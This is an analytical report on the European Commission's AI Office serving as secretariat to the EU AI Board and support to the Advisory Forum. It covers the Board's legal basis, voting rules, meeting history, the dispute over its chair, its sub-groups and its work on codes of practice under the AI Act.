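# DG CONNECT as secretariat to the European AI Board and the Advisory Forum

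## The two bodies and the AI Office's legal duties towards them

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board) and the Advisory Forum advise on the application of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Board consists of representatives of the 27 member states, and the Forum consists of outside stakeholders from companies, civil society organisations and academia. Both depend on the AI Office to operate. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. The Act requires the AI Office to do more for the Board than for the Forum.

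### What the AI Act regulates and who enforces it

The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Article 1 sets out the main parts, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. The Act bans certain AI practices. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and transparency rules for certain other systems, such as those that generate images. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models that can serve many purposes and on which other companies build their products.

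The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Two kinds of national competent authorities oversee most AI systems, meaning the finished applications. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can act against those that break the rules. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

The exceptions to this division grew in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office exclusively competent for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, such as a chatbot built on its maker's own model. The AI Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that constitute, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National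 authorities remain responsible for some systems even where one company made both model and system, including AI in products under EU product-safety law and AI for the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for businesses that only use another company's system. A market surveillance authority that suspects an infringement within the AI Office's competence can ask it to step in, and the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will.

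Enforcement by the AI Office and the national authorities began on 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Much of the national authorities' work is therefore still to come. Authorities in 27 countries will have to apply the same text in the same way, and the Board's main purpose is to help them do so.

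### The AI Office as a part of DG CONNECT

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure, not an agency, under Article 1 of the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The European Commission set up the office several months before the AI Act became law so that preparations could start early. The office works under DG CONNECT's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal procedures.

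The AI Act takes the same position. In Osborne Clarke's text, it defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that every reference to the AI Office is to be read as a reference to the Commission. The Commission is therefore legally responsible for any task the Act gives to the AI Office.

The office's staff and money come from existing sources too. Under Article 8 of the Commission's Decision, the office's officials are DG CONNECT staff who already worked on the subject or were reassigned from other work. Administrative funds redeployed from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, pay for external staff. The programme's AI budget covers operating costs.

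The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 of the Act under which the AI Office must receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budgetary procedure. The paragraph concerns the office's duties and powers "in relation to the enforcement" of the Act. It is debatable whether that phrase covers running meetings for an advisory board. The preamble's call for enough permanent personnel with in-depth technical expertise suggests investigators rather than secretariat staff. Neither the paragraph nor the preamble reserves a share of the office's resources for secretariat work.

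### The AI Board: composition and tasks

Article 65 of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, sets the Board's membership. Each member state designates one representative for three years, renewable once, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 65* page. The preamble to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints alongside *Article 66*, allows states to choose anyone from a public entity who has the necessary competences and powers, so some may send a ministry official and others the head of a regulator.

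Those powers are the more demanding condition. Each member state must ensure that its representative:

- has the competences and powers at home to contribute actively to the Board's tasks;
- serves as the single contact point for the Board and, where appropriate, for stakeholders;
- can bring about consistency and coordination among the country's own authorities, for instance by collecting data and information from them.

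A country may divide its supervision of AI among several authorities, but only one person represents them all on the Board. If that person cannot get the other authorities to cooperate, the country may not carry out what the Board agrees.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes part as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote. The Board may invite other authorities, bodies or experts case by case. The European Commission's page on the Board also lists the EEA-EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as observers, although Article 65 does not mention them. A member state representative chairs the Board, and national authorities also meet in its sub-groups.

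The Board advises and assists the Commission and the member states so that they apply the Act consistently and effectively. Article 66, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists fifteen points, several of which concern the national authorities. The Board may help coordinate these authorities, collect and share expertise and good practice, assess what training their staff need, and work towards common administrative practices, including for regulatory sandboxes. These are controlled settings where companies can try out new AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Board may also advise the Commission on guidance documents, international questions and the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models.

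The Board's formal acts are recommendations and written opinions. It can issue them at the Commission's request or on its own initiative, on any matter related to implementing the Act. These matters include codes of practice, Commission guidelines, technical standards, the preparation of delegated and implementing acts (the detailed rules the Commission adopts under the Act), and changes to the list of high-risk uses or to the prohibitions.

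None of these acts binds anyone. Article 66 gives the Board no power to fine a company, to take a product off the market or to instruct a national authority. Some of its opinions do carry extra weight, because the Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to take "utmost account" of them in three cases:

- when it assesses whether a code of practice for general-purpose models covers the legal obligations;
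- when it assesses a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content;
- when it writes guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale.

The Commission has to consider the Board's view seriously in these cases, but it still takes the decision. The same law also requires the Board to adopt recommendations on AI literacy, which was previously optional. AI literacy means the skills people need to use AI systems in an informed way. These recommendations are also only advice for the Commission and the member states.

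The Board's views have some practical effect. On 1 August 2025 the Board and the European Commission confirmed that the code of practice for general-purpose models was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission, the Board has also endorsed a set of answers on how the AI Act and EU law on medical devices work together. Manufacturers have good reason to follow such a text, since the authorities that will inspect their products helped produce it.

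### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The Advisory Forum gives the Board and the Commission technical expertise and advice from outside government. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and five EU agencies and standards organisations are permanent members (European Commission, *Article 67*). The Forum adopts its own rules of procedure, elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. Article 67 provides for it to prepare opinions, recommendations and written contributions "at the request of the Board or the ...", but does not mention the Forum acting on its own initiative, as Article 66 does for the Board. The Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for new technical standards and when it drafts common specifications, which are used where suitable standards are missing (artificialintelligenceact.eu,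 *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Forum is much newer than the Board. The Commission announced its members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, a permanent member, gave 19 June as the date of the first meeting (FRA, 2026).

The Scientific Panel is a separate group of 60 independent experts who advise mainly on general-purpose AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. Experts sit in a personal capacity and may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU or EEA-EFTA countries. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model, and the Board may then give the European Commission an opinion on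 the alert. Market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which control over AI models had been lost.

### Secretariat and administrative support

Article 65(8) of the Act makes the AI Office the Board's secretariat. Article 3(2)(h) of the Commission's Decision repeats this and extends it to the Board's sub-groups. Article 67 of the Act does not provide the Forum with a secretariat. Only the Decision covers support for the Forum, and it uses the weaker term "administrative support", qualified by "where applicable".

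| | AI Board | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Article 65(8); Decision, Article 3(2)(h) | Decision, Article 3(2)(h) |
| AI Office's role | Secretariat | Administrative support |
| Meetings | Convenes them when the Chair requests | Organises them |
| Agenda | Prepares it, in line with the Board's tasks and rules of procedure | No provision |
| Sub-groups | Secretariat for these as well | No provision |
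| Other work | No further list in Article 65(8) | Administrative set-up, preparation of relevant documents |

The everyday work for the two bodies probably differs less than the table suggests, because both need someone to send invitations and circulate papers. The Decision mentions the administrative set-up, meetings and documents at the end of a sentence that covers all the bodies, so these tasks can be read as belonging to the Board's secretariat too.

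Who prepares the agenda is a more important difference. Whoever does so influences what the members discuss, in what order and with which papers, even if the members can later change the agenda. The Commission prepares the Board's agenda. It is also the main recipient of the Board's advice and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the Board may comment on that work. The Act sets some limits. The agenda must follow the Board's tasks and rules of procedure, meetings are called at the request of a Chair from the member states, and Article 65(7) requires the Board to be organised so as to safeguard its objectivity and impartiality. Neither the Act nor the Decision reserves the Forum's agenda for the AI Office, and the Forum's members can decide in their own rules who prepares it.

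The two duties also differ in how easily they can change. Only the EU's legislators can amend Article 65, and in 2026 they amended Articles 64 and 69 but left Articles 65 to 68 unchanged. The Commission can revise its own Decision, and the preamble mentions a possible revision after the Act's adoption. At first, the Decision was also the basis for the AI Office's service to the Board, which met four times before the Act's governance chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025.

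The Commission's duty to support the Forum is lighter than its duty to support the Board, but it has more control over who sits on the Forum. It appoints all the Forum's members except the five permanent ones, whereas member states choose the people who sit on the Board. The Commission is also one of the two bodies that can request the Forum's opinions.

The AI Office may do more than the 2024 wording describes. The Decision mentioned the Scientific Panel and the Forum together under "administrative support", but in March 2025 the European Commission made the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the panel's joint secretariat. Their tasks go well beyond organising meetings and include managing conflicts of interest and checking that the panel follows its rules of procedure. The Act expressly provides for an implementing regulation on the panel,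 but Article 67 provides for none on the Forum. Any broader role for the AI Office in the Forum would be set by the Forum's terms of reference, which the Commission keeps in its Register of Commission Expert Groups, or by the rules that the members adopt. The AI Office already has at least one power that goes beyond support, as it may invite stakeholders to join as observers, according to the Commission's page on the Forum.

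## Preparing and running the AI Board's meetings

The AI Act leaves most details of the AI Office's secretariat work to the Board's rules of procedure. The Board adopted its first rules in September 2024 and held its first ten meetings under them. In November 2026 it endorsed new rules, which will first apply at the meeting expected in March 2027.

### From invitation to minutes

Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), the AI Office convenes the Board's meetings in consultation with the Chair. The office can therefore call a meeting on its own initiative, whereas Article 65 of the Act mentions only meetings that the Chair requests. It must convene a meeting if the Chair or a simple majority of the members asks for one. The office must announce the date of a physical meeting 30 calendar days ahead, while ten days are normally enough for a virtual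 meeting.

The office sends a draft agenda with the invitation. It writes the draft in consultation with the Chair, and both must consider any items that members suggest. If at least three member states make a reasoned request, the office "should" add their item. The rules use "shall" for most other duties, so the three states have a strong claim to a place on the draft agenda but perhaps not a right to one. Members can also propose items at the meeting itself, because the Board adopts the agenda at the start and can change it then. But an item added that late comes without papers, and officials who have not consulted colleagues at home may be unwilling to commit themselves.

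The papers, including any draft opinions and recommendations, must reach members seven calendar days before the meeting. In urgent cases the Chair can shorten this to three days. Even a week is short for a representative who first has to gather the views of several national authorities.

Representatives may bring national experts, but the AI Office may limit each delegation to two people at an in-person meeting. Member states normally pay for travel, and the Commission reimburses it only in exceptional cases, for no more than one person per country.

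After the meeting, the office circulates a list of action points within ten days. It drafts the minutes under the Chair's responsibility and circulates them within 30 days, and at least 14 days before the next meeting. The minutes appear to count as accepted if no member objects within seven days, although the adopted text of this rule lacks the word "not" and literally means the opposite.

The AI Office must also publish the agenda, the list of participants and the minutes, which it does in the Commission's Register of Expert Groups. It may remove confidential passages from the minutes in consultation with the Chair. The rules set no deadline for publication.

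### How the Board votes

The Board aims for consensus. If no member objects, the Chair can declare a text on the agenda adopted without a vote. If any member insists on a formal vote, the text needs a simple majority of all the Board's members, which is 14 of the 27 member states. Being absent or abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against.

Silence has the opposite effect in a written procedure, which is a vote by correspondence. The AI Office sends out the text and sets a deadline of at least five working days, and a state that does not reply counts as agreeing. Suppose that three states support a text, 12 oppose it and 12 take no part:

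| | Vote at a meeting | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 3 | 3 |
| Against | 12 | 12 |
| Absent or silent | 12 | 12 |
| Total counted in favour (14 needed) | 3 | 15 |
| Result | Rejected | Adopted |

At a meeting, supporters of a text need 14 votes to adopt it, whereas in a written procedure opponents need 14 votes to block it, assuming that no state replies with an abstention. It also takes 14 states to end the written procedure and have the matter discussed at a meeting, so the 12 opponents in the example can do neither.

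The silence rule is practical, because officials who forget to answer an email could otherwise block a text that nobody minds. But it also favours whoever wrote the text, which will often be the AI Office. The office and the Chair may invite comments for at least 14 days before the vote, but do not have to.

Changing the rules of procedure requires a two-thirds majority of the member states' representatives, or 18 votes. Ten states can therefore block a change, which mattered when the Board tried to reform its chairmanship.

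### Ten meetings in just over two years

The Board's future members held a preparatory meeting on 19 June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. All the member states sent delegates to discuss national approaches to the Act and the Board's role, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board* (2024). Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT, and Lucilla Sioli, the Director of the AI Office, attended for the Commission.

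The AI Board held its first formal meeting in Brussels on 10 September 2024 (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). The Board adopted its rules and heard three member states outline their plans for national supervision. According to Bertuzzi's article for the news service MLex, *EU's AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel* (2024), the Commission reported on the Scientific Panel and on its guidelines about prohibited practices.

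The second meeting, on 10 December 2024, lasted a full day. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) lists presentations by Austria and Norway on AI literacy, and by Malta, Finland and Slovenia on national governance. The people leading work on the code of practice for general-purpose models also reported their progress.

The European Commission lists ten formal meetings up to November 2026. The chairs of the fourth, fifth and sixth meetings in the table follow the schedule in the 2024 rules.

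| Meeting | Date | Chair | Some of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 September 2024 | Rotation not yet started | Rules of procedure |
| 2 | 10 December 2024 | Hungary | Terms of reference for sub-groups |
| 3 | 24 March 2025 | Poland | Decision to review the rules |
| 4 | 30 June 2025 | Poland | Technical standards (planned in March) |
| 5 | 24 October 2025 | Denmark | Ukraine attends for the first time |
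| 6 | 4 December 2025 | Denmark | Extension of the rotating chair (due for decision) |
| 7 | 20 March 2026 | Cyprus | Draft code on marking AI-generated content |
| 8 | 11 June 2026 | Cyprus | Announcement of Moldova's observer status |
| 9 | 17 September 2026 | Ireland | Moldova attends for the first time |
| 10 | 18 November 2026 | Ireland | New rules of procedure |

The rules require only two meetings a year. The Board held four in 2025 and four more by mid-November 2026, so the AI Office has had to prepare a meeting about every three months. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises on the EU's law on online platforms, meets slightly more often. It held its 14th regular meeting in June 2025 and, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026), its 21st on 19 November 2026.

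### The secretariat at work in March 2025

The minutes of the third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), record much of what the AI Office does for the Board. Before the meeting, the office surveyed member states on their plans for national authorities, held a technical briefing and sent members a list of points for decision. At the meeting, it reported on its guidelines and on the code of practice for general-purpose models, and its AI safety team briefed members on recent technical developments. The Board also adopted the office's proposal for joint action to publicise the Act and help companies comply.

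At the meeting, the office committed to sharing the survey results and preparing guidance on notifying authorities and penalties. It also scheduled two online briefings for April. The minutes are dated 23 April, 30 days after the meeting and the last day the rules allowed.

The list of participants includes 26 member states, all except Romania. Nothing went to a formal vote, so Romania's absence did not affect any result.

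Several members wanted the Commission to consult member states more and to give them longer to respond. They raised this while discussing the AI Office's guidelines and the code of practice, so they probably meant the time for commenting on drafts rather than the seven-day rule for meeting papers.

Another member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes, but the minutes do not include them. The minutes mostly attribute views to "several AI Board members", so an outside reader cannot tell which government asked for longer consultations or which had doubts about a proposal. The Board agreed that members who want their position in the minutes must ask for this when they speak, which leaves anonymity as the normal practice.

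### Observers

The 2024 rules give the EEA-EFTA countries observer status and let the AI Office admit candidate countries and other non-EU countries as observers if the Commission's services and the Board agree. Observers may join the discussion but cannot vote, and members can ask the Chair to exclude them from particular items.

Two candidate countries have joined in this way. Ukraine asked for observer status in March 2025 and first took part on 24 October, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025), from the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. At the eighth meeting, the Cypriot chair announced that Moldova had also become an observer, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported. Moldova first attended in September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

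The secretariats of the European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees also asked to become observers, but their request has made less progress. The Board discussed it in March 2025 and decided "to further analyse" it. The minutes record no reason, and the outcome does not appear to be public. The Commission's page on the Board does not list the Parliament as an observer, but it also omits Ukraine and Moldova, so the omission is weak evidence of a refusal.

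Members of the European Parliament can also get information from the Parliament's own working group on the AI Act, where Sioli presented the Digital Omnibus. Such briefings give them the Commission's account, but an observer on the Board would also hear what the national governments think of it.

### The dispute over the chair

The Act leaves the method of selecting the Chair to the rules of procedure. In 2024 the Board tied the post to the presidency of the Council of the EU, which rotates every six months, so Hungary, Poland and Denmark would chair in turn until the end of 2025. Euronews (2024) described this as an interim arrangement until the chairmanship could be made more stable. The rules set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for deciding how to select the Chair and how long the Chair would serve.

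The drawback of the rotation is that each Chair has little time to learn the job. Since the start of 2025, each country that has held the chair has led exactly two meetings before handing over, while the AI Office has stayed throughout.

Work on a replacement began in March 2025, when the Board accepted one representative's proposal for a sub-group to review the rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Rules of Procedure’ AI Board sub-group* (2025) shows that the AI Office wrote to the member states' ambassadors on 2 April to ask for nominations by 15 May. Around the start of October, MLex's *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* reported that the Board was expected to have an elected head from early 2026.

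Austria proposed clarifying the AI Office's role, reforming the procedures for meetings and decisions, and redefining the Board's relations with its working groups, according to *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (Bertuzzi, 13 October 2025). The proposal could have shifted influence from the Commission to an elected Chair. It was unclear how many other member states supported it.

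In early November the reform seemed likely to proceed in stages. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform*, members still had to decide how long the Chair's term would be and how many times it could be renewed, but a first election in December was possible. Three weeks later the plan had stalled, with member states unable to agree on how to approach the changes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, expected them to extend the rotation until June 2026. The rules did not provide for a Chair after 31 December 2025, so even the extension probably needed 18 votes.

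The rotation lasted well beyond June. Cyprus chaired the Board in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second, with Jean Carberry as Chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Board endorsed its new rules on 18 November 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) announced that chairs will now be elected for two-year terms.

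The Commission mentioned no other change and did not include the new text in its announcement, so it is unclear whether a Chair can serve a second term or what happened to Austria's other ideas. The Board had little room to act on some of them, because the Act makes the AI Office its secretariat and gives it the task of preparing the agenda, and the Board's own rules cannot override the Act. The Board could, however, have given members more time to read papers, turned the three-state request into a firm right or dropped the silence rule.

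### Should the Commission run the Board's secretariat?

The Commission has practical advantages as a secretariat. Its staff work on the guidelines that the Board discusses and can explain them in detail. National authorities often lack such staff, and at the March 2025 meeting members mentioned limited resources and difficulty finding technical expertise. The AI Office also provided continuity while the chair changed every six months. A separate secretariat would need its own budget and would probably have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

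The main objection is that the AI Office prepares the discussion of its own work. It drafts the agenda, supplies the papers and writes the minutes. It decides with the Chair what to remove from the minutes before publication. Letters to the Chair also go through the AI Office.

The Commission's accounts of the meetings suggest that its own plans take up a good part of the agenda. In March 2026, for example, it presented its action plan for AI in Europe and its strategy for using AI in industry, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Members welcomed a similar presentation in 2025, and national officials have good reason to want early news of EU plans, so this does not prove that the Commission misuses its position. A more likely problem is that some work never starts, because the Board has no staff of its own and will find it hard to write an opinion that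 the Commission does not want.

Other EU boards divide these roles differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has the most independent secretariat. Under Article 75 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Data Protection Supervisor provides the staff, but they work only on the instructions of the EDPB's Chair. The members elect the Chair for five years, and the Commission takes part without a vote.

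The EDPB's members also have more control over the record than the AI Board's members do. At the 106th plenary meeting, they amended and adopted the previous minutes, then agreed on the public version (EDPB, 2026). The AI Board's 2024 rules leave the public version to the AI Office and the Chair.

The EDPB arguably needs this independence more than the AI Board does, because it can take binding decisions in disputes between national authorities, and EU law requires those authorities to be independent of their governments. The AI Board only gives advice, and ministry officials may sit on it.

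The Commission has a larger role in the European Board for Digital Services. Under Article 62 of the Digital Services Act, it chairs the board, convenes its meetings and prepares the agenda, but has no vote. Even so, the minutes and an attendance list for the June 2025 meeting are public, published with the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2025). The European Health Data Space Board, which deals with health data sharing, has two co-chairs, one from a member state and one from the Commission. The Commission also provides the board's secretariat, as the European Commission (2026) confirmed in rules for that board.

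Member states have more control over the AI Board than over the digital services or health data boards, but less than data protection authorities have over the EDPB. The EDPB's secretariat takes its instructions from the EDPB's Chair, although its staff belong to another institution. The AI Board could copy this by having a few AI Office officials work under its Chair, which would keep the Commission's expertise available. This would probably need the Commission's agreement or a change to the Act, because the Board's rules cannot give the Chair authority over Commission staff. Without such an arrangement, member states' control will depend largely on whether Chairs with two years in the post use their say over the agenda more actively than their predecessors could in six months.

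## Coordinating national authorities through the Board's sub-groups

The Board meets about four times a year, which leaves its members little time for technical detail, so national officials handle it in sub-groups. The AI Office has more control in the sub-groups than in the Board because it chairs them, whereas a member state chairs the Board.

### How a sub-group starts and who runs it

Under the European AI Board's 2024 rules, the AI Office, in consultation with the Board's Chair, proposes a sub-group's terms of reference, which cover its tasks, membership and way of working. The Board adopts the terms. Each member state appoints its own officials to the sub-group and may choose its Board representative or subject specialists. Sub-groups can be standing or temporary, and temporary ones must dissolve once they finish their task.

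Some sub-groups started work before the Board had approved their terms of reference. The European Commission's minutes for March 2025 record that all the sub-groups from the first two phases were already meeting regularly. The Board then adopted the terms for the second phase. The groups had discussed their own draft terms beforehand, so national specialists had some say in what they would work on.

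The members of a sub-group may elect a co-chair from among themselves, but the 2024 rules give the co-chair no specific tasks. The AI Office chairs the sub-group and reports to the Board in that role. It also acts as secretariat and drafts the minutes. National officials can argue for changes to a text, but the AI Office is usually in the best position to decide which version they discuss next and how to report their disagreements to the Board.

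The Board can still reject or amend what a sub-group sends it, but representatives may hesitate to reopen a text that their own specialists have discussed for months, especially with only a week to read it. Outsiders see less of the sub-groups' work, because the duty to publish agendas and minutes expressly covers only the Board's meetings.

The AI Office has the most influence when a sub-group comments on the Commission's own guidelines, and less when the national delegations supply the content, as they did for a report on technical standards. The Commission's summary of the rules endorsed in November 2026 mentions no change to how the sub-groups work.

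### The three phases

The Board agreed at its first meeting, in September 2024, to set up sub-groups in phases. The first two phases were complete by March 2025, and the third was due in the second half of that year. The Board also created groups for needs that arose along the way, such as the review of its rules. Commission documents name at least eight sub-groups:

| Sub-group | Set up | Known work |
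|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI ("GPAI Steering Group") | By March 2025 | Invited to a briefing on the draft code for general-purpose models |
| Regulatory sandboxes | By March 2025 | Has a network of financial supervisors as observer |
| Standards | Unclear | Three reports on technical standards |
| AI Act and medical devices | Unclear | Joint answers to common questions |
| Rules of procedure | Agreed in March 2025 | Review of the Board's rules |
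| Market surveillance authorities | Phase III, second half of 2025 | Standing forum for these authorities |
| Notifying authorities | Phase III, second half of 2025 | Standing forum for these authorities |
| Transparency | Autumn 2025 | Code and guidelines on AI-generated content |

### The two standing sub-groups

Article 65(6) of the Act requires the Board to have two standing sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The AI Office asked for nominations to both on 28 July 2025 and planned the first meetings for early autumn (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, 2025).

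The market surveillance group is also the administrative cooperation group (ADCO) for the AI Act. ADCOs are the EU's usual forum for authorities that enforce the same product law, and there are others for toys and machinery. They help authorities apply the law uniformly, develop common methods and organise joint projects. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can attend their meetings.

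This group has more freedom than the other sub-groups, which assist the Board and report to it. When it acts as the ADCO, the 2024 rules guarantee its independence and let it adopt recommendations. The AI Office chairs it, as it does the other sub-groups. Since August 2026 the Office has also had the powers of a market surveillance authority over some AI systems, so the chair is now an enforcer like the group's members.

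Each country sends one technical expert and a substitute from the authority that is its single point of contact for market surveillance. Authorities that share supervision within a country, such as a product-safety agency and a data protection authority, therefore have to agree on a national position first.

The notifying authorities' group deals with the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Several Board members asked for guidance on this subject in March 2025, and the Digital Omnibus has since added new questions. Certification bodies already approved under some EU product laws can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, they can make a single application for both approvals. If notifying authorities judge those applications differently, a body that fails in one country might have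 passed in another.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, five days after the AI Office sent its letter. The office advised countries that had not yet done so to nominate people provisionally from the authorities they expected to choose. It gave no reason, but waiting would probably have left many seats empty, and late countries had the most to learn from the others. But a provisional member cannot commit an authority that does not yet have its powers, and the government may choose a different authority.

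### One case from start to finish: the transparency code

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do both, and its history shows where the Board and its sub-group could have influence.

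The AI Office opened a call for participants in drafting the code of practice on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. The Board decided to set up a transparency sub-group as work on the code and related guidelines began. In *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) asked each government to nominate one expert and one substitute. Her letter is dated 24 September, but she did not sign it until 3 October, leaving governments 12 days to reply by the 15 October deadline. The sub-group's first meeting was due on 23 October.

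The AI Office asked for officials from ministries, not from market surveillance authorities. Many countries had no such authority at the time, so this was a practical choice. But the officials who discussed the code might not be the ones who later judge whether companies comply with Article 50.

Companies, civil society organisations and academics took part in two working groups on the code under independent chairs, one for providers and one for users of generative AI. The sub-group did not write the code. The second draft, which the Board discussed on 20 March 2026, took account of comments that member states had sent through the Board and feedback from hundreds of other participants and observers. The final code came out on 10 June, and the Board reviewed it the next day, when it was too late to change the text.

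The Board still had to decide whether the code was good enough. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026, and the Board reached the same conclusion on 9 July. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that companies could sign before these assessments, but that their signatures depended on both being positive. The Board could therefore have withheld an approval that companies wanted.

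Companies that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance in every member state. Those that do not sign must show compliance by other means, and different market surveillance authorities will assess them individually. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

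The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

### The two codes compared

The code for general-purpose AI models went through a similar procedure a year earlier, with less time to spare:

| | General-purpose AI code | Transparency code |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 12 | 8 |
| Board's finding of adequacy | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
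| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Time between the two | 1 day | 24 days |

Neither finding falls on the date of one of the Board's ten formal meetings, so the Board probably used its written procedure both times. Under that procedure, a state that does not reply counts as agreeing, so the published results show little about how many governments actively supported either code.

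The transparency code was also one of the last texts that the Board could assess in its own right. The original Act required both the AI Office and the Board to assess codes of practice. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a single assessment by the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion but can now approve a code that the Board considers inadequate. The Board still helps monitor whether the codes for general-purpose models achieve their aims.

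In a related change, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The preamble gives no separate reason for ending the Board's own assessment. A single assessment is quicker and avoids conflicting results, but it also removes one of the few points at which national governments could stop something the Commission wanted.

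### Papers on standards and medical devices

The European Commission lists four other documents that the Board has endorsed, three of them from the sub-group on standards. Technical standards matter because a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

One paper explains to the public how Europe's standards bodies are preparing these standards for high-risk AI. Another tracks related work in international organisations such as ISO. The third reports where national delegations see a need for further standards over the following 12 months. Each delegation consulted authorities, standards experts, industry and researchers, then sent one combined answer to a survey. This paper could influence what the Commission asks the standards bodies to write next. The Commission must also consult the Advisory Forum on those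 requests.

The fourth document answers common questions about AI in medical devices. A Board sub-group wrote it with experts from the Medical Device Coordination Group, the equivalent forum for medical device authorities. The Board's rules allow such joint work, which is useful here because a manufacturer of diagnostic software may have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. The sub-group and the experts plan to update and expand the answers regularly.

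The list does not include any document from the two standing sub-groups, where the authorities themselves meet.

### How many authorities are in place

Many member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. This count is nine months old and probably higher now. It also covers only the contact points, so some of the other 19 countries may have named authorities without notifying the Commission of a contact point.

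The delays continued after enforcement began. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark, which had chaired the Board in late 2025, had not yet named a national supervisor. The article was about the new transparency rules, so Denmark may already have had authorities for other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission, member states were still updating the Board in November 2026 on their work to appoint market surveillance authorities.

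The preamble to the Digital Omnibus cites delays in establishing national authorities and producing technical standards as a reason for postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. The Board could compare national plans and circulate good examples, but it could not make a government or parliament act faster.

### Staffing, penalties and sandboxes

The Board's discussions about national enforcement have had modest results so far. Neither the Board nor the AI Office can fund a national authority, so the shortages that members raised in March 2025 are for governments to solve. The Digital Omnibus guarantees adequate resources only for the AI Office. It also allows the office to appoint experts from national authorities to help with its own monitoring, if those authorities agree.

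The AI Office is short of specialists too. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Sharing experts may help both sides in a particular case, but it does not increase their total number.

The AI Office promised guidance after members asked for a more coordinated approach to penalties, but the Board has not published an endorsed document on them. Member states still write their own penalty rules within the Act's maximum fines, so the same breach could cost a company much more in one country than in another.

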